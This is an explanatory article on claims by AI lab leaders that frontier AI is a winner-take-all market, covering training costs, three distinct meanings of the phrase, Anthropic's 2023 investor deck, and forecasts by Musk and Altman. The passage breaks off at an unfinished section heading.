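# AI lab leaders' claims that frontier AI is a winner-take-all market

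## What does it mean to call frontier AI a winner-take-all market?

In a winner-take-all market, one firm ends up with nearly all the sales or profit. Since before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some leaders of AI companies have told investors, colleagues and the public that the most advanced AI may become such a market, or that whoever leads in it may become impossible to catch. The best-known such statement is in a pitch deck that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prepared for investors in 2023. Other leaders expect several firms to share the business. The two groups are sometimes talking about different things, because "winner-take-all" covers at least three different predictions.

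### Frontier models and what they cost

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its date. Capability is hard to measure, so researchers often use training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if, at its release, it was among the ten models trained with the most compute. A lab is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Most labs keep their models' trained parameters private and sell access to the models. Some release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models.

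A training cycle is the period in which a lab builds one generation of models, from planning to release. The lab first has to find enough chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Staff then run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and test ideas before starting the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly 10% of it on final runs for released models. They estimated the share at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The final run can last months, though Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep it to about nine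 at most. A generation that needs a new data centre can therefore take two years or more from first commitment to release, even though labs put out smaller updates every few months.

Each generation has also cost far more than the one before. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5-fold a year. This is roughly what one would expect, because training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4). Spending by whole companies has risen too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*,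 which puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

A lab without a rich parent company cannot pay for this out of earnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why with made-up round numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion of profit. But the lab is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, so the company loses money even though each model is profitable. Investors have to cover the difference before anyone knows what the next model will earn. Overestimating those earnings can bankrupt a lab. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion,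 nothing could save Anthropic.

This is why the fundraising is so large. Patience (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic closed a $65 billion round in 2026, days before it filed a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Even Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Investors who put up billions for a model that does not exist yet will want to know why competitors won't take the profit, and one possible answer is that nobody will be able to catch up.

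### Three claims under one phrase

People use "winner-take-all" loosely. In *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper on alternatives to giant general-purpose models, the phrase describes a market in which a small number of dominant players take most of the profit. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics working paper, use it for a single dominant firm. And a lab leader who says that rivals will never catch up may not be talking about sales at all. Three claims need to stay apart:

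- (a) One firm will take nearly all sales of frontier AI.
- (b) The leading group, meaning the labs whose models are at or near the frontier, will be closed to newcomers.
- (c) The leader's lead in capability will become uncatchable: rivals will be unable to close it however much they spend.

Only (a) describes a winner-take-all market in the strict sense. If one or two firms take most of the sales but smaller rivals survive, the market is winner-take-most, which is a much weaker claim.

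Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company called Alder makes its assistant the default on nearly every phone in the world, and hardly anyone changes it. Alder has 95% of sales, but its model is no better than those of six rivals, two of which started last year. Claim (a) is true here, but the leading group is open to new companies and Alder has no real lead in capability.

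Now suppose that a competitive model requires $200 billion of data centres. Four labs have them, and no investor will back a fifth. The four split the customers about evenly, and the lead changes hands every few months. Only (b) is true. In *Who Wins AI?*, a policy analysis for a European audience, Gahntz (2026) describes a similar scenario called "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil and few companies can afford to build them. He treats the interchangeability of models and the capital needed to build them as separate questions, which gives four possible markets. He thinks only "Big AI", where models stay distinct and entry stays expensive, would justify the frontier labs' valuations. Even there, he expects the profits of an oligopoly (a market with a few sellers), not those of a monopoly.

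Claim (c) can be true on its own, because a lead that no one can close may still be small. Suppose a lab called Birch gets so much help from each model in building the next that it stays eight months ahead however much its rivals spend. New labs keep getting to within eight months of Birch, which is close enough to the frontier to count as part of the leading group. Most customers find a model of that age good enough and buy the cheapest, so Birch has a fifth of sales.

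In practice the three would often reinforce each other. A lab that was years ahead would probably sell more, and a lab with most of the sales could pay for more compute, but each of those steps needs its own argument.

The belief matters for safety because lab leaders who expect the race to have one permanent winner have a reason to hurry and to skip precautions that take time. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned that competition for the whole market could push developers to race each other and release unsafe models quickly.

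### Network effects and entry costs

Economics textbooks describe two main routes by which a market ends up in few hands.

A network effect means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Social networks are the standard example. If 60 of your friends are on one network and 40 are on another, you will probably join the first, which makes it slightly more attractive to the next person. A small early lead can grow this way until one network dominates, even if its product is no better. Markets with network effects tend towards a single firm because a new rival starts with no users, even if it has a better design and plenty of money.

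High entry costs work differently. They are one kind of barrier to entry, which is a cost or scarce resource that keeps new firms out of a market. In the July 2025 final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation*, the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, found that cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, must invest heavily in data centres, networks and servers. It also found that this money is largely sunk, meaning a firm that gives up cannot get it back, and that larger providers have lower average costs. But a cloud customer gains little from other companies using the same provider, so nothing pulls everyone towards the biggest one. Firms stop entering when one more could not earn back its investment. Suppose an industry has $120 billion a year left after running costs, and staying competitive costs each firm $30 billion a year. Four firms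 can break even. A fifth would push the average firm into loss, so a sensible investor would stay out even if it had the money to enter.

Usually a few firms end up with most of the market. One example is cloud infrastructure, which Amodei has compared with AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of worldwide business spending on it in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. In the third quarter of 2025, their shares were 29%, 20% and 13% respectively, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

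Frontier AI looks more like cloud computing than like a social network. Korinek and Vipra point out that training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is comparatively cheap, while a ChatGPT user gets little direct benefit when other people join. They acknowledge that frontier AI resembles a social network in two ways. Developers can use data from users to improve a model, though this is not the main source of better quality, and users tend to stay with what they know. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* separates models from the products built on them. It links high fixed and sunk costs to an oligopoly among model developers, and network effects to the risk that one firm comes to dominate particular applications. Since labs sell both models and applications, a lab could have no rivals in some application and still be one of several model developers.

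Such a market tends to have room for a few firms, but rising costs can reduce that number. If staying competitive in the example above cost $120 billion a year and the market did not grow, there would be room for only one firm. Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure of this kind towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market is also growing, and they left open whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

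Neither route directly produces a lead that rivals can't close. The usual argument for such a lead is that the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Korinek and Vipra note that this feedback loop widens the lead only if further progress does not get harder too fast. Copying works against the lead, since rivals read publications, pick up rumours, and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If most of the research budget goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows could reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the three companies they studied and found the evidence inconclusive.

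### What would count against each claim

A fair reading of "nearly all sales" is 90% of revenue from frontier models. Claim (a) fails if a second lab keeps a substantial share or if the top seller loses its place. Revenue is a better measure than users, because many users pay nothing. However, AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which scales the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a year, and for a fast-growing company this is more than it has earned over the past year. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, products built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models took 69% of spending on generative AI, with 39% going to OpenAI and 30% to Microsoft. Spending was very concentrated, but even the combined share was well short of 90%.

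Claim (b) fails if a lab that was outside the leading group when someone made the claim later gets in with a model it trained itself. For example, Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model had reached the top three labs on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the market was to someone willing to spend enough. But an entry that only the very rich can manage is consistent with a high barrier, so entry by a newcomer with modest funds would be much stronger evidence against the claim. A long list of developers is weaker evidence. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, but a cheap model with middling performance can earn a place on that list, so the count reflects price competition more than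 who can reach the frontier.

Claim (c) fails if a rival matches or beats the leader's best model within about one training cycle, and fails more clearly if the lead changes hands repeatedly. The comparison has to be with the leader's newest model. GPT-4 had a significant lead in September 2023. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models ranked above the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's latest model still ranked first. That model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's in a given vote, which is evidence against a runaway lead.

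Evidence for (c) would be a gap that holds or widens over several generations while rivals spend comparable sums. Gaps in benchmark points can be roughly converted into time. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point lead is worth about six months. Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have a stronger one in-house. A prediction about the best models of 2025 and 2026 concerns the cycles that come after them, and by December 2026 little of that time has passed. A lead of a few months is therefore hardly evidence for such a prediction, although a rival that has already caught up is strong evidence against it.

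## What did Anthropic tell investors in 2023?

On 6 April 2023, the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck it had obtained, which Anthropic was showing to possible investors. Anthropic was raising a Series C, usually the third large round in which a startup sells shares to venture capital funds. Former OpenAI staff had founded the company about two years earlier, among them Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Anthropic had released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, and it had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

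### The plan

AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarised the story the next day. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend about $1 billion within 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, which was to be ten times as powerful as the best AI of the day. Training it would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs". In the round then under way, Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. When it wrote the deck, it had already raised half of the $300 million from a "confidential investor".

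Anthropic had raised $704 million in its first two rounds, so the plan called for about seven times that amount in new funding. The Series C closed in May at $450 million, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. Amazon's initial payment was only $1.25 billion, but within six months Anthropic had commitments for most of what it had hoped to raise in two years.

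Anthropic also described the planned model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". AIwire connects the phrase with constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and then learns from ratings given by an AI instead of human raters. This saves human labour in one stage of training. Although the phrase sounds like recursive self-improvement, the method does not involve a model designing its own successor.

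### A close reading of the key sentence

Two sentences of the deck drew most of the attention. Anthropic wrote that the models it planned "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also said it believed "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The sentence uses the plural "companies", so it does not predict a single winner, but it does not rule one out either. "Teams that win the final take home the cup" is also plural, and only one team wins a final. If Anthropic had expected to be alone at the top, though, it would probably have written "the company". A small leading group that included Anthropic was also easier to promise in April 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and had far more money.

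"Anyone" is harder to interpret. It could mean only newcomers, or it could include the labs that were already competing in 2023. Taken literally, it means anyone who has not trained one of the best 2025/26 models. A lab that was near the frontier in 2023 and then fell behind would be as unable to catch up as a startup founded in 2027.

"Too far ahead" and "catch up" are about capability. The sentence contains nothing on market share, prices or profits, so it doesn't amount to claim (a), that one firm will take nearly all sales. It comes closest to claim (b), that the leading group will be closed to newcomers, but with the reasoning of claim (c), that a lead in capability will become uncatchable. Which of the two it supports depends on how one reads "companies" and "anyone":

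| Who trains the best 2025/26 models | Who cannot catch up | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | Every other lab | (c) | A second lab matches the leader in a later cycle |
| A few labs | Newcomers only | (b) | A new lab joins the group |
| A few labs | Newcomers, and existing labs that fell behind | (b), in a stronger form | Any lab outside the group in 2025/26 joins it later |

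If the group consists of a few labs, they can overtake one another every month without contradicting the prediction, which makes it much harder to disprove than it sounds. Anthropic also didn't specify how many companies would be in the group or how large a gap counts as "too far".

The phrase "subsequent cycles" means the claim can be fully tested only after the 2025/26 models. With a training cycle of about two years, the first complete cycle after 2026 would end around 2028. The sentence doesn't rule out catching up before then and, if anything, implies that the race would stay open until 2025 or 2026. For an investor, this amounts to a deadline. Two years of fundraising from spring 2023 would end in spring 2025, when work on the decisive models should be well under way, and money invested later might come too late to put a company in the leading group. The dates fit this reading, but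 Anthropic did not state it in the passages that became public.

The two sentences also differ in confidence. Anthropic told investors that the models "could" begin to automate the economy, but that the companies that train the best ones "will" be out of reach. If the second claim depends on the first, one would expect it to be less certain.

### How a better model might pay for the next one

The reported passages give no reason for the prediction, so readers can only infer whether it depends on the first claim. The order of the sentences suggests that it does. If a model can do a large part of the economy's work, the company selling it earns a great deal of money, which it spends on compute to train a better model, win more customers and earn more. Its rivals have less to spend and fall further behind in each cycle.

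A small calculation shows what this loop needs in order to work. Imagine two labs that spend all their revenue on training compute, and give the leader twice as much compute as the follower. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of two is worth about five months (log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43 years). Now assume that a leader with *r* times the follower's compute earns *rᵏ* times the follower's revenue, and that this sets the ratio of their compute in the next cycle. The exponent *k* measures how strongly customers favour the better model. Each cycle then multiplies the lead, measured in months, by *k*:

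- With *k* = 1.5, a five-month lead grows to about 17 months after three cycles.
- With *k* = 1, it stays at five months indefinitely.
- With *k* = 0.5, it shrinks to about three weeks after three cycles.

For the leader to get further ahead, its revenue advantage has to be proportionally larger than its compute advantage. That might happen if some valuable work is just beyond the second-best model, so that customers with that kind of work all buy from the leader, but it won't happen if most customers are content with a slightly older model at a lower price. There is also the odd but possible case of *k* = 1, in which the leader is never caught but never gets further ahead.

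The calculation also counts only money from sales. Google can pay for training with its advertising revenue, and startups can raise money from investors, who are free to back the second or third lab if they think it has a chance. Anthropic has needed investors throughout. Its pitch deck was itself a way around the loop, because Anthropic was behind the leading lab and was asking investors to fund compute that its sales could not yet cover.

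Anthropic's own growth partly fits the loop, since its sales and compute spending both rose steeply. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology, a technology newsletter, and most of it came from companies that use Claude models in their own products. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, about ten times what it had planned to spend on Claude-Next in 18 months. But OpenAI had the customers in 2023, and Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, against Anthropic's fourfold. If revenue from the best-known product had been decisive, one would expect OpenAI's spending to have grown faster.

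The words "subsequent cycles" also fit the other route to an uncatchable lead, in which models speed up the research itself. The text supports the revenue loop better, since Anthropic mentioned the economy just before making the prediction.

### Would Anthropic have wanted such a lead?

The first reactions were mostly about the concentration of power. VentureBeat tied the deck to a debate about "industrial capture", the worry that a handful of people and companies control the field's resources and knowledge. It noted that cloud providers were rationing chips and that startups couldn't find enough to build their own AI software. That same week, the *New York Times* reported on an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who wrote that in technological shifts the first company with a product is "the long-term winner just because they got started first". Schillace was writing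 about the advantage of launching early, whereas Anthropic's argument was about training the best models two or three years later.

As a counterpoint, VentureBeat noted that several developers had just released cheaper open models, some built on Meta's LLaMA, and that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had drawn 5,000 people to a meetup in San Francisco. Yet Stability AI, one of the best-known open-model developers, was reportedly spending its money quickly. Small companies could build on open models, but few could raise the capital still needed to train frontier models.

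Many readers on AI safety forums reacted badly to the deck because they had thought of Anthropic as the cautious lab. Some saw it as evidence of an arms race. Others thought Anthropic was only keeping pace with OpenAI, and one person asked people to stop using the phrase "arms race" in case it encouraged one.

The sharper dispute came about a year later, around the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic's first round, had the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen had understood something similar. Critics compared these accounts with the deck. If Amodei hoped to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, but was telling others that he would avoid any meaningful lead, one of the two audiences seemed to have been misled.

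Branwen saw no direct contradiction, because a lab can have the best model without releasing it, and a promise about launches doesn't cover capability. He also described a market in which the deck's sentence would be true even if Anthropic stayed in second place. In it, two labs have the best models, and a third company considers spending $10 billion to compete. It knows that if it gets close, the two will cut their prices or release something better they have held back. The newcomer would end up third, with few reasons for anyone to buy its model, and could go bankrupt, so nobody tries. Branwen compared this with Intel and AMD in processors, where competing was possible but dangerous because the incumbents had improvements in reserve.

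Another participant similarly read the sentence as being about newcomers. Anthropic could aim to be far enough ahead that new entrants such as Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, would struggle to keep up, the participant said, even if Anthropic was level with OpenAI or behind it.

One objection is that an investor would not have read it that way. An investor asked for a very large sum would assume that "anyone" includes OpenAI, the competitor Anthropic said it wanted to take on. It would also be strange to raise billions while promising never to sell a substantially better product than the main rival. Branwen answered that stranger pitches had succeeded, alluding to OpenAI, which had told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

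Both sides had a point, but they were partly arguing about different questions. Read literally, the sentence is compatible with restraint, since it describes several companies at the front and is about training models rather than releasing them. As a pitch, it only makes sense if Anthropic meant to be one of those companies, which requires building frontier models whether or not it releases them first. There is some evidence that Anthropic treated building and releasing separately. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer there, told a reporter in 2023 that the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022 but held it back because it did not think it could release the system safely.

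Anthropic never made the commitment a hard public promise, and people outside the company knew of it mainly by word of mouth and from a few vague remarks. One participant in the debate remembered a much looser strategy, in which Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities where safety research needed it. If that is right, the deck conflicts more with what some people believed about Anthropic than with anything the company had promised. Some also pointed out that startups routinely oversell to venture capitalists, so the sentence may not reliably reflect what Amodei expected.

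AIwire asked Anthropic for comment in April 2023, but its article includes no reply. Daniela Amodei discussed fundraising in general that spring, shortly before the Series C closed. She said that if investors cared only about their return, "we just might not be the right company for them to invest in", and that Anthropic was very open about this. Her remarks partly show how the company presented its priorities, but they don't clarify whom it meant by "anyone".

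### The compute forecast

The technical figures are easier to check. The most precise is 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute Anthropic planned to use to train a model. TechCrunch described this as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the day had used. But OpenAI had probably already used about twice that much to train GPT-4, which it had released three weeks earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from roughly 1×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵.

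One forum reader suggested that the comparison dated from before GPT-4 came out. That would only partly explain the "ten times" figure. Minerva, a Google model from June 2022, had used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and the planned run was only about three times as large. It is also unclear what "ten times" as powerful meant. There was no agreed scale for measuring capability in 2023, so nobody can now say whether Anthropic managed it.

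The $1 billion is also puzzling because 10²⁵ FLOP should cost far less. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip running at full speed would need about 300 years. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about 800 chip-years, or 7 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, that comes to about $20 million. On the slower chips that most labs had in early 2023, the run would take about three times as long but still cost less than a tenth of the planned $1 billion. Anthropic may have been counting experiments, staff, data and failed attempts, or buying hardware it expected to use for years. Either way, the final training run can't have been the main expense, which fits what Denain and Wu later found about OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

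Three and a half years later, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a similar record the month before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* highlighted Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted him as adding that many used "considerably less", and noted that the FLOP figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

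So most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the compute that Anthropic had planned for Claude-Next in 2023. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, a frontier model in spring 2026 would have used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, at least 25 times as much as most of these models. Part of the gap may come from errors in the trend, since outsiders have to estimate compute for models whose makers keep it secret. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

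The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He considered 3×10²⁶ FLOP plausible for the first version of Fable 5, which would be 30 times the deck's number. But Anthropic did say that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of capabilities when they came out.

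These figures make the simplest version of the revenue loop hard to believe. By the same arithmetic as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $200 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Plenty of companies could afford that. If rivals still can't match the result, they must lack the experiments that show which algorithms work, the data, or the compute needed to serve customers. A leader can probably keep its experiments and data secret only for a while. IT之家 reports that McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, although he cannot see their data.

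In its 2023 deck, Anthropic presented 10²⁵ FLOP to investors as the scale of its most ambitious model. When it later supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called the law's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended using the figure in its deck, 10²⁵, as the threshold for large developers, as IT之家 also reports, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

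## Which other lab leaders said rivals could not catch up?

Anthropic's 2023 deck is the best-known statement of this kind, but Elon Musk made a bolder one in 2018, when he told OpenAI's leaders that Google was about to leave everyone else behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said it was hopeless for small companies to compete with OpenAI, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX told investors they had growing advantages. Most of these statements come with conditions that greatly affect what they predict.

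### Musk on Google's lead

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their main competitor was Google, which owned two of the strongest research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' private emails about that competition, with some passages blacked out, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It chose emails that supported its side of the dispute.

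Musk was worried about DeepMind by February 2016, when he guessed that its chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", a habit that may also have shaped his later forecasts. In another email that year, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he expressed concern about power rather than sales, writing that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

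Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, gave a more technical reason to fear falling behind. In June 2017 he explained that a large cluster of computers used to let a lab run more experiments but not speed up any single big one, so university labs could compete with Google. New methods had since let researchers use hundreds of chips for one experiment, and "the minimum necessary cluster for being competitive" had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. This is an early form of the reasoning behind claim (b), that the leading group will be closed to newcomers. But Sutskever thought AGI might take less than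 $10 billion of hardware in total.

The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise that kind of money, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board, and the talks collapsed in September 2017. On 31 January 2018 he forwarded the others an email about the top AI institutions. According to Telecomlive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman that OpenAI is on path of certain failure*, which draws on a book by Sebastian Mallaby, the email contained a chart in which DeepMind and Google Brain dominated AI research. Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without immediate and dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

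Musk's statement comes closer to predicting a single winner than any other confirmed statement by a lab leader. It doesn't mention customers or revenue, so it is nearer to claim (c), an uncatchable lead in capability, than to claim (a), one firm taking nearly all sales. The evidence for it was thin. Musk apparently had in mind a chart of papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which Brockman discussed in his reply that evening. Brockman explained that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of their work. He did not want OpenAI to win regardless of the consequences, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had talked to.

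Musk preferred to merge OpenAI with Tesla, his car company. In early February he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it exactly right. *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, an earlier post by OpenAI (2024), includes an email in which he wrote that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Even with Tesla, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. The others did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk resigned as co-chair later that month.

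Musk repeated the forecast more starkly on 26 December 2018. He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant compared with Google at 0%, "Not 1%," unless it drastically changed how it worked and how much money it had. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He also wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. The Tech Emails Files, an archive that includes exhibits from the trial, gives the name as Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos' rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

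Strictly speaking, this is weaker than claim (c), because Musk said how much money it would take to close the lead. But he had given OpenAI only a small chance even with Tesla's money, so he apparently doubted that money would be enough.

### How Musk's forecast turned out

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year. That was about seven times everything the nonprofit had raised in donations, but far less than billions a year. Altman knew the money would not last, and in October he told a conference that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

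OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and for much of that year it was clearly ahead of Google. Musk had once expected every AI company except Google to become irrelevant, but he founded a new one, xAI, the same month GPT-4 came out.

In Musk's defence, his 0% forecast applied only if OpenAI did not change, and it did. It took on investors, raised far more money and concentrated its computing power on a few large projects. The forecast is hard to refute because we can't know how OpenAI would have done after 2018 without Microsoft's $1 billion. But Musk was wrong about how much money OpenAI needed and how soon. OpenAI started with that $1 billion and overtook Google, which had far more money, chips and researchers throughout.

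Part of the reason is that Musk was judging the two companies by their research up to 2018, and the technology that mattered most came later. Nine days before the 0% email, Altman had sent him an update mostly about video games and robot hands. It also mentioned fast progress on language, and Altman hoped OpenAI would have "a good dialogue bot" within a year. The bot that put OpenAI ahead took four years.

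OpenAI's lead didn't last either. Telecomlive reports that Altman declared a company-wide "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini was surging and Anthropic was growing fast.

### The profit cap of 2019

OpenAI's for-profit arm limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now". A cap of 100 times matters only if a company becomes enormously profitable, since a $10 million investment would have to return more than $1 billion before the cap took effect.

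Six years later, when OpenAI wanted to replace the cap with ordinary shares, Altman told employees in a letter that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025, *Evolving OpenAI's structure*).

This is the best confirmed evidence that OpenAI's leaders once took the idea of a single winner seriously. But it is only a recollection of something that "might" have happened, and "dominant" could refer to sales, capability or both. Altman also had a reason to stress how much the market had changed, because he was arguing for removing a limit on what investors could earn.

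### Altman in India

On 7 June 2023, Altman spoke at an *Economic Times* event in India (Mollman, 2023). Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in the region, asked him how a team from India might build a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt for many products. *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong* (Bhagat, 2023) described the question as being about a startup with around $10 million.

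Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". According to DailyAI's transcription, he added, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to like trying anyway", and said he believed both. Zee News also quotes the "totally hopeless" phrase but words the end of the answer slightly differently. Anandan answered that Indian entrepreneurs intended to try. Two days later, CP Gurnani, chief executive of the IT company Tech Mahindra, tweeted "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED."

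The remark supports a narrow version of claim (b), because Altman was talking about a newcomer with very little money and did not say it was hopeless for Google or Anthropic to compete. He was plainly right about the cost of a frontier model. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's planned model, GPT-4's final training run alone would have cost roughly $40 million. A startup with $10 million could have paid for only about a quarter of that, even if it spent nothing on staff or experiments.

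But "foundation models" includes many models that are smaller and cheaper than GPT-4. Altman returned to the subject in a conversation with India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, in Delhi on 5 February 2025. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying that his earlier remark was "maybe" taken out of context, and that he had made it "at a very specific time when there was a certain scaling thing". He still thought it was expensive to "stay on frontier of pre-trained models" (pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training), but he now considered low-cost language models feasible.

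So Altman kept his claim about the frontier and dropped the rest. He said this about two weeks after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's at a far lower price. If he had meant only the frontier in 2023, he could have said so, and fewer people would have taken offence.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

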